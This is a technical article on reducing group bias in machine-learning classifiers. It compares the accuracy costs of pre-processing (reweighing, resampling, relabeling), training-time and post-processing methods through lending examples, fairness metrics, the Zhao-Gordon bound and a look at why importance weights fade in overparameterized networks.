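# Pre-processing and post-processing bias mitigation for deep models, and their accuracy cost compared with training-time methods

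## Where bias can be reduced, and how the accuracy cost is measured

Bias mitigation in machine learning means changing a predictive system so that it treats demographic groups more equally. Most of the research concerns classifiers, models that sort people or objects into categories, such as applicants who will repay a loan and those who will default, or scans with and without a tumor. A classifier trained on past records can be right most of the time and still reject creditworthy members of one group far more often than those of another. Engineers can intervene before, during or after training, and each intervention usually lowers accuracy somewhat. Researchers often say that intervening during training lowers it least. How far this holds for deep neural networks, most of which can fit their training data almost perfectly, depends partly on what one counts as a cost.

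### One lending model, three places to change it

Suppose a bank wants to predict from an application form whether the applicant will repay a loan. X is the information on the form, Y is the outcome (1 for repayment, 0 for default) and A is the sensitive attribute, such as sex or race, that defines the groups. The model converts X into a score, ideally the probability that Y = 1. The bank lends when the score exceeds a threshold, and Ŷ is that decision. If a bad loan and a wrongly refused one cost the same, the best threshold is one half, as Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan explain in the textbook chapter *Classification*. A bank that loses more on a default than on a wrongly refused loan should set the threshold higher. A score equal to the true probability that Y = 1 given X is Bayes-optimal, meaning no predictor using the same features could do better.

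Deleting A from the form does little to reduce bias, because many features correlate weakly with group membership and together they can predict it well. A flexible model therefore reconstructs A from the remaining features. *Fairness in Deep Learning* (Du, Yang and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from medical imaging, where a network can identify a patient's sex from a picture of the retina in which even ophthalmologists see no cue.

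The bank therefore has to act on the data, the training or the decisions. Pre-processing changes the training data, or the features computed from them, before the classifier is trained. The bank might give extra weight to past borrowers from the disadvantaged group who repaid, or transform the features until they contain little information about A. A training-time method, also called in-processing, changes the loss, the constraints or the training procedure, for instance by adding a penalty that grows with the gap between groups. Post-processing changes the trained model's decisions without changing the model. The simplest version uses group thresholds, which set a separate score cutoff for each group.

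Practical constraints often determine the choice of method before anyone compares accuracy. Pre-processing works with any model that follows it, while training-time methods require access to the training pipeline. Post-processing needs the model's scores and usually each applicant's group at the moment of decision, which law or privacy may rule out. Researchers have studied training-time methods most and post-processing least. Of the 341 publications on tabular data that Hort, Chen and colleagues (2022) collected for *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers*, 212 used training-time methods, 123 used pre-processing and 56 used post-processing, with some using more than one.

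### Four ways to measure unequal treatment

Suppose the bank scores 100 applicants from each of two groups and applies the same threshold to everyone. In group 1, 60 applicants would repay, compared with 20 in group 2, so the groups' base rates (the shares who would repay) are 60% and 20%.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, accepted (true positives) | 54 | 12 |
| Would repay, refused (false negatives) | 6 | 8 |
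| Would default, accepted (false positives) | 8 | 4 |
| Would default, refused (true negatives) | 32 | 76 |

Demographic parity requires that each group receive positive decisions at the same rate:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 2)

The bank accepts 62 of 100 applicants in group 1 and 16 of 100 in group 2, a gap of 46 percentage points.

Equal opportunity looks only at people who would repay, and requires the same true positive rate in each group:

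P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = 2)

Here the rates are 54/60, or 90%, and 12/20, or 60%. Equalized odds adds a second condition, the same false positive rate:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = 2)

The model fails that too, with 8/40 (20%) against 4/80 (5%).

Worst-group accuracy is the smallest value of P(Ŷ = Y | A = g) over all groups g. The model predicts correctly for 86 applicants in group 1 and 88 in group 2, so worst-group accuracy is 86%. The group with the lowest accuracy, group 1, gets most of the loans. Accuracy is high in group 2 because most of its members would default and the bank refuses nearly all of them. Refusing everyone in group 2 would still give 80% accuracy for that group. A method that improves one of these measures can leave another unchanged or make it worse.

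Demographic parity does not depend on Y. A perfect classifier would accept 60% of group 1 and 20% of group 2, which violates demographic parity but satisfies equalized odds. Pessach and Shmueli (2020), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, count this as an advantage of equalized odds, but note that the measure relies on the recorded outcomes being correct. If past discrimination shaped those outcomes, equal error rates are weaker evidence of fairness.

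None of the parity measures requires making anyone better off. The bank could satisfy equal opportunity by refusing 18 more creditworthy applicants in group 1, which would lower that group's true positive rate from 90% to 60% without approving anyone else in group 2. Researchers call this leveling down.

### Why the level of disparity has to match

Most methods have an adjustable setting, such as the weight on a fairness penalty, that trades accuracy for a smaller disparity. The trade-off curve shows the best accuracy a method reaches at each permitted level of disparity. It is also called a Pareto frontier, which *OxonFair* (Delaney, Fu and colleagues, 2024) defines as a set of solutions where improving one measure worsens the other. At a given disparity, the method with the higher curve loses less accuracy. The curves can cross, so a method that loses less accuracy than another for a modest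 correction may lose more for a full one.

A single point from such a curve can easily mislead. Du and colleagues trained a small neural network on Adult, a US census dataset in which the task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000, with sex as the sensitive attribute. They measured demographic parity as the ratio of the two groups' positive rates, where 1 is perfect. Without any fairness method, the network reached 83.6% accuracy and a ratio of 0.35. Reweighting the training data, a pre-processing method, gave 83.2% and 0.65. A training-time penalty called Prejudice Remover gave 81.7% and 0.96. Reweighting lowered accuracy by 0.4 points and the penalty by 1.9, but these figures do not rank the two methods, because the penalty nearly closed the gap between the groups and reweighting did not.

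One method can be ranked above another, at least for the settings tested, when it does better on both accuracy and fairness. On Adult, Prejudice Remover beat a second pre-processing method, Optimized Pre-processing, which reached 77.8% and 0.57. The order reversed on COMPAS, a set of records about US criminal defendants with race as the sensitive attribute, with Optimized Pre-processing reaching 66.5% and 0.96 and Prejudice Remover 63.5% and 0.94. These results are averages of three runs on two datasets, so they are weak evidence about how the methods compare in general.

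Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, identify unequal disparity levels and unequal base models as two common errors in earlier comparisons. If a team compares a weak classifier with group thresholds to a strong one trained with a fairness penalty, the difference in accuracy comes largely from the classifiers. A method's accuracy cost is the drop in accuracy from its own base model, at a stated level of disparity.

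The measured drop in accuracy can even be negative, meaning that accuracy improves. Delaney and colleagues note that enforcing fairness sometimes appears not to reduce accuracy, and they attribute this mostly to ordinary training, which minimizes a smooth loss instead of maximizing accuracy directly. A fairness method that searches over thresholds to maximize accuracy can therefore also correct a badly tuned base model.

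### The part of the cost that no method avoids

Some of the accuracy loss under demographic parity occurs whichever method is used. Zhao and Gordon (2019) prove a lower bound on it in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*.

Let p₁ and p₂ be the base rates of the two groups, and suppose the bank satisfies demographic parity by accepting the same share q of each. If 60 applicants in group 1 would repay and the bank accepts only 40, it has refused at least 20 people who would have repaid. If 20 in group 2 would repay and the bank accepts 40, at least 20 of its loans there are bad. In general, the error rate of a group is at least the distance between its base rate and its acceptance rate:

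Err₁ ≥ |p₁ − q| and Err₂ ≥ |q − p₂|

Adding the two, and using the fact that a detour through q cannot be shorter than the direct distance from p₁ to p₂, gives

Err₁ + Err₂ ≥ |p₁ − q| + |q − p₂| ≥ |p₁ − p₂|

With base rates of 60% and 20%, the two error rates add up to at least 40 percentage points. The derivation uses only the final decisions, so this minimum holds whether the bank changed its data, its training or its thresholds.

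Before mitigation, the two groups' error rates in the lending example were 14% and 12%, a sum of 26 points. Parity raises that sum by at least 14 points, to at least 40. The worse error rate must be at least half the base-rate gap, so worst-group accuracy can be at most 80%. Because the groups are the same size, overall accuracy also falls from 87% to at most 80%. If a method reached parity with 77% accuracy, the bank would have lost 10 points, of which at most three would be due to the method.

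The bound gives both groups equal weight, however small one of them is. If group 2 made up a tenth of all applicants, a bank with perfect foresight could accept 60% of both groups, make no errors in group 1, and have all 40 points of error in group 2. Its overall accuracy would still be 96%, and that figure alone would not show that all the errors were in group 2.

When a gap of size d remains between the acceptance rates, the same reasoning gives a lower floor:

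Err₁ + Err₂ ≥ |p₁ − p₂| − d

If a bank tolerates a 10-point gap, the floor drops from 40 points to 30. The unavoidable accuracy cost therefore depends on the disparity, which is another reason to compare methods at the same level of disparity. Equal opportunity and equalized odds have no such floor, since a perfect classifier meets both. They still have an accuracy cost because real classifiers make mistakes at different rates in different groups.

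Zhao and Gordon also ran an experiment on Adult that shows how large the avoidable part can be. The base rates are 31.0% for men and 11.3% for women. Their base model, a network with three hidden layers, had an overall error of 15.7% and an acceptance gap of 18.9 points. They then added an adversary, a second network that learns to predict sex from the first network's last hidden layer, and penalized the first network whenever the adversary succeeded. With a penalty weight of 5, the gap shrank to 3.2 points and the overall error rose to 16.6%. Raising the weight to 50 reduced the gap by only another 0.4 points, to 2.8, but raised the error by 3.5 points, to 20.1%. In that step, the summed error of the two groups rose from 29.5 to 36.0 points while the floor on that sum rose by only 0.4, so most of the rise probably came from the method.

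The bound can be quite loose. In the same results, the floor at the strongest setting was about 17 points, while the measured sum was 36. Even the base model's sum, 27.5, exceeded the full base-rate gap of 19.7, so the bound alone does not establish that parity on Adult must reduce accuracy. A sharper floor would require the Bayes-optimal score, which nobody has for real data. In practice, researchers judge a method's extra accuracy loss against the best curve anyone has produced.

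### The claim, and why it is in dispute

Some researchers still think training-time methods reduce bias with the least loss of accuracy. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, writes that these methods "typically achieve the most optimal mathematical trade-off between utility and fairness". Pessach and Shmueli hold that post-processing methods "typically obtain inferior results" because they act so late. *Fairness in Rankings and Recommendations* (2021) makes the same comparison for systems that order search results or products.

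Caton and Haas (2020) write in *Fairness in Machine Learning* that only training-time methods can optimize for fairness while the model is learning. These methods can search for features that serve both accuracy and fairness, whereas post-processing has to work with the scores it receives. Pre-processing alters the data without regard to the model that will use them, and Ferrara warns that it can destroy legitimate predictive patterns.

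This argument is about what training-time methods could achieve. It assumes that the optimization succeeds and that fairness on the training data carries over to new applicants. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan state the claim more cautiously. They say that training-time methods "can lead to the highest utility", and that post-processing is optimal under certain conditions.

The experimental results conflict. Pessach and Shmueli themselves report that early benchmarks found no method that was best in every case. In thousands of model evaluations on tabular data, Cruz and Hardt found that no other method they could feasibly test beat the trade-off curve of post-processing applied to the most accurate model. For images, however, *A Large-Scale Empirical Study on Improving the Fairness of Image Classification Models* (2024) reports that post-processing did clearly worse than training-time methods.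 Pre-processing did as well as they did, so the study supports the claim only for post-processing.

### Methods that fit more than one stage

Any verdict on a whole stage also depends on which methods one files under it, and researchers disagree about several. Reweighting is the plainest case. Delaney and colleagues list it under pre-processing and again under training-time methods. Both entries make sense, because a weight w acts by multiplying an example's contribution to the training loss:

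total loss = Σ wᵢ · loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Reweighting leaves the training records unchanged. It can be classed as pre-processing if the engineer fixes the weights before training, and as a training-time method if the weights change in response to the model's errors.

Fair representations, transformed inputs from which the sensitive attribute is meant to be unrecoverable, are harder to classify. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan define pre-processing as this kind of transformation, while Du and colleagues class the adversarial version as a training-time method. *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026) puts representation learning under pre-processing and adversarial debiasing under training, and Pessach and Shmueli list one early method, Learning Fair Representations, under both. The 3.5 points lost with the adversary on Adult would thus count against pre-processing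 in one survey and against training-time methods in another. It helps to ask whether the representation is finished before the classifier trains on it, or whether the two learn together.

Last-layer fine-tuning lies between training and post-processing. The engineer freezes a trained network except for its final layer, then retrains that layer with a fairness term in the loss. This is training, but it touches only the step that turns finished features into a score. Delaney and colleagues come to nearly the same place from the other side. They give a network two linear outputs on top of shared features B(x): f(x), which predicts the label, and g(x), which predicts the group. Group thresholds t then amount to accepting when f(x) − t·g(x) ≥ 0. Since both outputs are linear in B(x), with weights w and constants b, the left-hand side equals

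(w_f − t·w_g)·B(x) + (b_f − t·b_g)

which is a single new final layer. The thresholds have become ordinary network weights, and the finished model no longer needs to know anyone's group.

Troxell, Roemer and Montúfar (2026), in *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning*, also combine post-processing with training-time mitigation. Their "fairness layer" replaces a batch of raw predictions with the closest batch that satisfies a chosen constraint. Applied only after training, the layer would be a post-processing method, but they include it in the network during training, so the earlier layers learn to produce predictions that lose little accuracy when corrected.

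## Reweighting, resampling and relabeling the training data

The simplest pre-processing methods change how much each training example counts, how often it appears, or which label it carries, without changing its features. The aim is to remove the association between group and label in the training data so that the classifier learns less of it.

### Reweighing

The usual formula for the weights comes from Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, who called their method reweighing. An example from group a with label y gets the weight

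w(a, y) = P(a) · P(y) / P(a, y)

Each training example's weight is the share of examples that would have its group and label if the two were independent, divided by the share that actually have them. A combination that is rarer than it would be under independence gets a weight above 1, and a more common one gets a weight below 1.

Suppose the bank's records cover 1,000 past borrowers, 500 from each group. Group 1 had 300 borrowers who repaid, and group 2 had 100. The overall repayment rate is 40%, so if repayment were independent of group, each group would contain 200 people who repaid and 300 who defaulted.

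| | Actual number | Number if independent | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1, repaid | 300 | 200 | 0.67 |
| Group 1, defaulted | 200 | 300 | 1.5 |
| Group 2, repaid | 100 | 200 | 2 |
| Group 2, defaulted | 400 | 300 | 0.75 |

In the weighted data, both groups have a repayment rate of 40%. Each group still counts for 500 people, and the overall repayment rate has not changed.

The weights do change what the model learns to output. Let p be the true probability that an applicant with certain features, in a certain group, will repay. An ideal model trained on the weighted data would output

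w₊p / (w₊p + w₋(1 − p))

where w₊ and w₋ are the group's weights for repaid and defaulted loans. This is above one half when p > w₋ / (w₊ + w₋), which works out at 0.69 for group 1 and 0.27 for group 2. If the model can see each applicant's group and learns the probabilities accurately, reweighing therefore leads to the same decisions as group thresholds of 0.69 and 0.27. In this ideal case, pre-processing and post-processing have exactly the same accuracy cost.

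The base rates alone determine those two cutoffs, so the cutoffs may not equalize the acceptance rates. *Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness* (2025) reports that reweighing completely removed the gap between groups in the data on three benchmark datasets. Models trained on reweighted data usually close only part of the gap, as Du and colleagues' network did on Adult.

Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, studied whom reweighing harms. They ran each simulation 3,000 times with 10,000 people. An event such as an illness affected about 10% of one group and 7%, 10% or 13.5% of the other. They trained six kinds of classifier, including a neural network with hidden layers of 32 and 16 units. With logistic regression, reweighing roughly halved the gap between the groups' positive prediction rates, for instance from 4.1 to 2.1 percentage points.

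Reweighing changed overall accuracy by less than 0.1 points with every classifier, but it moved errors from one group to the other. When the group with more cases was a minority of 20%, its false negative rate (the share of real cases that the model misses) rose from 30.7% to 36.8% with logistic regression, or about 82 more missed cases per 10,000 members of the group. The rise with the neural network was similar, at 5.8 points. About three-quarters of the narrowing between the groups' false negative rates came from this increase, so most of the apparent improvement was leveling down. Minorities lose most because the weights pull each group's predictions toward the overall rate, which is closest to the majority's own rate.

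Accuracy could fall only slightly in these simulations because the base rates differed by at most 3.5 points, compared with 40 in the bank's records. The network was also small, so the result may not apply to high-capacity models, in which the effect of weights can fade during training. Results were less favorable in *Simulating Biases for Interpretable Fairness in Offline and Online Classifiers* (2025). With a fixed training set, reweighing lowered the classifier's performance in every scenario and usually improved fairness only slightly.

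### Undersampling, oversampling and synthetic examples

For learning algorithms that cannot use weights, Kamiran and Calders proposed resampling the data until each combination of group and label is as large as it would be if group and label were independent. The bank would drop 100 repayers from group 1 and 100 defaulters from group 2, and duplicate 100 defaulters in group 1 and 100 repayers in group 2. Uniform sampling chooses these people at random. Preferential sampling first trains a model to rank them, then drops and duplicates those nearest the decision boundary, on the theory that discrimination mostly affects borderline cases.

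Undersampling only deletes examples. A common version cuts all four combinations of group and outcome to the size of the smallest, which here is 100. That keeps 400 of the 1,000 examples and discards three-quarters of group 2's defaulters. Deep networks need a lot of data, so this can reduce accuracy. It also deletes more than demographic parity requires, since removing 250 repayers from group 1 would leave both groups with a repayment rate of 20% and keep 750 examples. Equalizing the four combinations also raises the overall repayment rate from 40% to 50%, so the model's scores will tend to be too high for real applicants unless the bank corrects them.

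Oversampling duplicates examples and removes none. To bring every combination up to 400, the bank would include each of the 100 repayers in group 2 four times. Four copies contribute as much to the training loss as one example with a weight of 4, and they contain no new information. A high-capacity model can memorize those 100 people and classify every copy correctly without learning what distinguishes other creditworthy members of group 2.

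Synthetic examples are meant to make memorization harder. The best-known method, SMOTE, takes an example x and a near neighbor x′ from the same class and creates a new point between them:

x_new = x + u(x′ − x), with u drawn at random between 0 and 1

Resampling for fairness can create new examples by interpolating between existing ones that share the same group and label. For example, if two borrowers earn $30,000 and $40,000, a third who earns $36,000 is plausible. Averaging the pixels of two faces does not usually produce a plausible face, so researchers often use generative networks for images instead. With either method, the new examples inherit any flaws in the originals, including flaws in their labels.

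The results for resampling depend heavily on the dataset. In *Contextual Fairness-Aware Practices in ML*, Parziale, Voria and colleagues (2025) tested eight common data and engineering practices on five datasets. Oversampling was one of the practices that balanced fairness and performance well. Together, the practices improved fairness significantly on credit data but not on the Adult dataset. The study used random forests, so it provides only indirect evidence about deep networks.

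### Massaging

Kamiran and Calders' third method, massaging, changes the labels. The bank first trains a model to rank borrowers by how likely they are to repay. It then relabels the highest-ranked defaulters in group 2 as having repaid, and the same number of the lowest-ranked repayers in group 1 as having defaulted. Relabeling borrowers near the decision boundary keeps the loss of accuracy small.

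Flipping M labels in each group narrows the gap by M/n₁ + M/n₂, where n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes. With n people in total and an initial gap of d, closing it completely takes

M = d · n₁ · n₂ / n

flips per group. For the bank this is 0.4 × 500 × 500 / 1,000 = 100, so 200 of the 1,000 labels change.

Measured accuracy then falls by construction. A model that learned the massaged labels perfectly would disagree with 200 of the original ones and score 80%. No better training could avoid this, because 80% is the bank's ceiling under demographic parity, whatever the method. Kamiran and Calders prove the general version. Starting from a perfect classifier and keeping the total number of positive decisions fixed, the smallest possible loss is

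accuracy lost = 2 · (n₁/n) · (n₂/n) · reduction in the gap

When the groups are the same size, each point of the gap that is closed lowers accuracy by half a point. If group 2 made up only a tenth of borrowers, closing the 40-point gap would lower accuracy by 7.2 points, or by 4 points if the bank could change the total number of loans.

Real classifiers lose less accuracy than this for the same reduction, because some of the changed decisions were already wrong. If a classifier is 85% accurate and the changes are random within each group, the expected loss is 2 × 0.85 − 1 = 0.7 times as large. Changing the least certain decisions first reduces the loss further, at least until no uncertain decisions remain.

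In Kamiran and Calders' own experiments, accuracy fell modestly. They changed only the training data and measured accuracy on the original labels. On the Adult dataset, preferential sampling reduced a decision tree's acceptance gap from 16.5 to 3.3 points, while accuracy fell from 86.1% to 84.3%. Massaging and preferential sampling gave the best combinations of accuracy and parity, while reweighing kept accuracy high but balanced the two less well. The survey *Fairness in Machine Learning* notes that reweighing can preserve more accuracy than relabeling, but this comparison is hard to interpret unless both methods reach the same disparity.

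Kamiran and Calders also compared their methods with two early training-time approaches, at gaps between 0 and 4 points. Pre-processing clearly beat modified naive Bayes classifiers and did about as well as decision trees grown under a fairness constraint. Kamiran and Calders were testing their own methods, on one dataset and without neural networks. Still, the result does not support the idea that pre-processing always loses more accuracy than training-time methods.

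In another experiment, more relevant to deep models, they massaged the data and trained nearest-neighbor classifiers, which label a person by a vote among the k most similar training examples. Accuracy and the remaining gap both rose as k increased from 1 to 19. With k = 1, the classifier reproduces essentially every training label, including the flipped ones, so it gets the full correction and the full loss of measured accuracy. A network that fits its training data almost perfectly should behave similarly. If so, massaging would keep its effect in high-capacity models better than reweighing does, though nearest-neighbor results alone are not enough to establish this.

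*ABCFair* (Defrance, Buyl and De Bie, 2024) tested ten fairness methods, including one that flips labels, on neural networks trained on US census data. On a task with 1.1 million records, the network without mitigation had an AUC of 81.2%. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. *ABCFair* measured disparity as the largest relative difference between a group's average score and the overall average.

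Defrance and colleagues found that, with one binary sensitive attribute, label flipping kept the AUC at 81.2% at every disparity limit they tried. But the original disparity was only 4.6%, so there was little to correct. When they considered several attributes at once, the original disparity was 17%, and label flipping could not bring it below even the loosest limit of 16%. A training-time penalty met every limit with no loss of AUC. This comparison favors the penalty because it can target several attributes at once and the label-flipping method cannot. They also found that pre-processing methods in general had difficulty reaching very low disparities, so their loss of accuracy at those levels is often unknown.

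### When the recorded labels are biased

All these accuracy figures are calculated as if the recorded labels were correct. If the labels are biased, a correct prediction can count as an error and lower the model's measured accuracy. *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research* (2021) makes this objection to the whole idea of a trade-off, arguing that if accuracy encodes past unfairness, giving up fairness for accuracy means preserving some of that unfairness.

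Suppose the bank's labels record a loan officer's judgment instead of actual repayment, and the officer wrongly marked 100 creditworthy people in group 2 as bad risks. A model that copied the officer would score 100% on the records but be right about only 90% of the borrowers, while a model that was right about every borrower would score 90% on the records. If massaging then flips exactly those 100 labels, along with 100 correct labels in group 1, the new labels are right for 90% of people, just as the old ones were. A model that copied the new labels would therefore be right about as many borrowers as one that copied the old labels, but it would score 20 points lower on the records.

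Testing this requires both biased and fair labels for the same data. Wick, Panda and Tristan, in *Unlocking Fairness*, simulated both and found that fairness and accuracy rose together when they measured accuracy on the fair labels. Real datasets with both are rare. Lenders and Calders (2022), in *A New Benchmarking Dataset for Fair ML*, provide one in which people's decisions were biased against men.

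Defrance and colleagues tested neural networks on a dataset of 856 students that pairs human predictions of their school results with the actual results. The networks learned from the human predictions. Fairer networks were less accurate when tested against those predictions but more accurate when tested against the actual results. The methods with the best trade-off between fairness and accuracy on the biased labels also tended to do worse on the less biased ones. Biased labels could therefore reverse a ranking of methods by measured accuracy loss. However, this is one small dataset, and the actual results may also contain some bias.

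Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann (2025), in *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing*, took a causal approach, imagining a fair world in which the sensitive attribute has no effect on the outcome, directly or through other features. They trained boosted decision trees on 25 simulated credit datasets with a gradually stronger fairness penalty. As the penalty grew, AUC fell on test data with the original bias but rose on test data from the fair world.

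Two pre-processing methods aim to reconstruct the fair world by moving a person to the same rank in the other group's distribution. For example, someone with more debt than 70% of their own group gets the debt level that exceeds 70% of the other group. On 83,808 mortgage applications from Wisconsin, the gap in positive predictions between Black and White applicants fell from 19.1 points to 1.1 with one method and 0.6 with the other. AUC fell from 0.716 on the original data to 0.712 and 0.713, respectively.

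Leininger and colleagues transformed the test data as well as the training data, so 0.712 is the AUC for predicting adjusted outcomes and 0.716 for predicting recorded ones. The difference between them therefore does not measure the accuracy loss on a common test. The method also requires a correct causal diagram and assumes that every effect of race on the outcome is unjust. The simulations show that a measured accuracy loss can be an artifact of biased labels, but the mortgage results cannot show how much of the loss in that data came from biased labels.

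Biased labels also limit what pre-processing can fix. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) reports that turning some of a disadvantaged group's positive training labels into negatives harmed fairness much more than reducing the group's share of the data. Resampling can add members of a group, but it cannot identify which of their labels are wrong. The problem extends to deep networks that outline objects in images. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) criticizes earlier fairness work on these networks for assuming that the human-drawn outlines are unbiased.

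*Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning* (2019) derives weights that in principle make training on biased labels equivalent to training on the true ones, assuming that whoever assigned the labels was trying to be accurate apart from the bias. Kamiran and Calders, wary of such assumptions, measured accuracy against the recorded labels. They accepted that insisting on accuracy is debatable when labels are biased, but any alternative standard requires guessing who was mislabeled and could favor methods built on the same guess.

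Whether reweighing helps or harms a group can depend entirely on whether the recorded labels are accurate. Ionescu and colleagues give the example of postpartum depression. If a minority group has more cases and doctors record them accurately, reweighing lowers the group's predicted risk and the model misses more real cases. If doctors screen the group less often, its recorded rate may be too low, and reweighing raises its predicted risk toward the true level. Their simulations used accurate labels, so the additional cases missed after reweighing were real errors.

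## Why weights lose their effect in networks that fit their training data

If the model learns the weighted probabilities accurately, reweighing the bank's records has the same effect as setting group thresholds of 0.69 and 0.27. But a high-capacity model can fit every past borrower individually, which leaves almost no training error for the weights to multiply.

### When no errors are left to trade

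Suppose ten past borrowers from group 2 filled in nearly identical forms, and three of them repaid. A simple model that gives all ten the same score makes three errors if it refuses them all and seven if it accepts them all, so refusing is better. Reweighing gives group 2's repayers a weight of 2 and its defaulters a weight of 0.75. The three errors then have a total weight of 6 and the seven have a total weight of 5.25, so accepting becomes better.

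A large network can use small differences between the forms, even irrelevant ones such as the exact loan amount, to give the three repayers high scores and the seven defaulters low ones. It then makes no errors, so the total penalty is zero whether the weight is 2 or 200. In the formula for the ideal weighted output, w₊p / (w₊p + w₋(1 − p)), the network has in effect set p to 1 or 0 for each borrower, and the result is 1 or 0 for any positive weights. Its prediction for an eleventh applicant depends on how it told the first ten apart.

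Some datasets cannot be fitted perfectly. For example, if two borrowers with identical forms had different outcomes, no model can fit both. Such pairs are common in tables with a few coarse features and very rare among photographs, so weights probably keep more of their effect on tabular data.

### The maximum-margin limit

Training usually continues after the last error has gone, because the logistic loss, the standard loss for classifiers, never reaches zero. Write y = +1 for repayment and y = −1 for default, and let a linear model accept when θ·x is positive. The margin m = y(θ·x) is then positive for every borrower the model classifies correctly, and the weighted loss is

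Σ wᵢ · log(1 + e^(−mᵢ))

The data are separable if some θ makes every margin positive. Doubling that θ doubles every margin, which lowers the loss without changing any decision. Gradient descent, which reduces the loss in small steps, therefore keeps making θ longer. When a margin is large, the loss on that example is close to w·e^(−m), and

w · e^(−m) = e^(−(m − log w))

A weight of w has the same effect as subtracting a fixed amount, log w, from the margin. A weight of 256 subtracts about 5.5, which is a large change when margins are around 3 but a negligible one when they are around 1,000.

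As θ grows, the points with the smallest margins account for nearly all of the remaining loss. The direction of θ tends toward the maximum-margin separator, the boundary that stays as far as possible from the nearest points:

maximize, over all θ of length 1, the smallest yᵢ(θ·xᵢ)

The maximum-margin boundary, which lies as far as possible from the nearest training points, does not depend on the points' weights. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, give a simple argument for this. A weight of 3 is equivalent to including the same point three times, and copies of a point do not move the boundary. The argument also covers oversampling. Undersampling removes points and massaging changes labels, so both can move the boundary.

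Four borrowers are enough to show the process. Two repayers are at (2, 1) and (2, −1), and two defaulters are at (−2, 1) and (−2, −1). The second coordinate drops out by symmetry, so the score is a·x₁ + b. If each repayer has a weight of 256 and the loss is approximately w·e^(−m), then for a given steepness a, the loss is lowest when b = ½ log 256, or 2.77. This puts the boundary at x₁ = −2.77/a.

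| Steepness a | Boundary, equal weights | Boundary, repayers weighted 256 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −2.77 |
| 2 | 0 | −1.39 |
| 4 | 0 | −0.69 |
| 10 | 0 | −0.28 |
| 100 | 0 | −0.03 |

At a = 1, the weighted model accepts all four borrowers, including both defaulters. Once a passes 1.39, it classifies all four correctly, but the boundary keeps moving toward the midpoint as a grows. The model accepts a new applicant at x₁ = −1 until a reaches 2.77 and refuses them after that.

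Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, proved that for a linear model on separable data, weights change how fast training approaches the maximum-margin direction but not the direction itself. Training converges fastest when the largest weights are on the points nearest the boundary. If the data are not separable, the weights help determine the final solution, which is why they work in simple models.

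Training approaches the limit extremely slowly, with the distance shrinking in proportion to 1/log t, where t is the number of steps. In the four-borrower example, going from a = 2 to a = 10 takes about nine million times as many steps as reaching a = 2. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, count this slowness as a limitation of the maximum-margin explanation. The theorem gives the end point of training, but experiments are needed to show how much of the weights' effect disappears in the time that people train networks.

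### How quickly the effect fades in real networks

Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, ran the first systematic experiments. They trained a network with five convolutional layers to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 images of each from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. They varied the relative weight of the two classes from 256:1 to 1:256, trained for 1,000 epochs (passes through the data), and recorded the share of test images that the network labeled as dogs.

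Early in training, that share depended strongly on the weights. By the end, the two had no clear relationship, and all the networks without regularization had test accuracies between 80% and 85%. On an average test image, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models agreed on the label, compared with 78% of models with the same weights but different random starting points. The comparison is slightly uneven because each of the 17 models was a majority vote over nine runs. Still, changing the weights by a factor of thousands evidently mattered little more than changing the random seed.

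The result held for other image classes, for another optimizer, and when Byrd and Lipton deliberately mislabeled 5% of the training images. It also held for BERT, a language model, which they trained to recognize paraphrases. People usually fine-tune BERT for three or four epochs, but the effect of extreme weights took more than 100 epochs to settle. So many practitioners may stop training while their weights still influence the model.

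Three common training techniques had different effects on the weights:

- **L2 regularization**, a penalty on the squared size of the parameters, restored part of the effect. It stops θ from growing without limit, which in the four-borrower example would hold a at some finite value and keep the boundary off-center.
- **Dropout**, which switches off random units during training, restored nothing. It does not penalize large parameters.
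- **Batch normalization**, which rescales the signals between layers, seemed to preserve some of the effect. A residual network still responded to the weights after 1,000 epochs with batch normalization but not without it. Byrd and Lipton could not explain why.

Under L2 regularization, the weights keep part of their effect on the decisions, but how much depends on the strength of the penalty, which is unrelated to fairness. An engineer therefore cannot calculate the right weights from the base rates alone.

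*Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (Vo, 2025) repeated the cat and dog experiment with weights from 128:1 to 1:128 and three random seeds, and found broadly similar results. By about epoch 230, every network labeled half the test images as dogs. L2 regularization again restored part of the weights' effect and dropout did not, but only when the training data had equal numbers of cats and dogs. When one animal outnumbered the other by up to 16 to 1, weights did not correct the imbalance, with or without L2 regularization. This is discouraging for fairness, where weights are usually used because some combinations of group and label are rare.

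Zhao and Thrampoulidis explain why weights help early in training. In their simplified network, the time needed to learn a distinction is inversely proportional to how strongly it shows up in the training labels. If common classes have R times as many examples as rare ones, telling the rare classes apart takes √R times as long as telling the common ones apart, or 3.2 times as long for R = 10. With weights proportional to one over the square root of class size, the slowest distinction takes 1.13 times as long as the fastest for R = 10, and at most 1.42 times as long for any R.

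The same order appeared in a small network trained on handwritten digits, with 100 examples of each of two digits and 10 of each of two others. Without weights, the network separated the common digits by step 40 and the rare ones only by step 183. With weights, it learned all four together by about step 70. Both versions eventually fit the training data.

### Larger models and the smallest group

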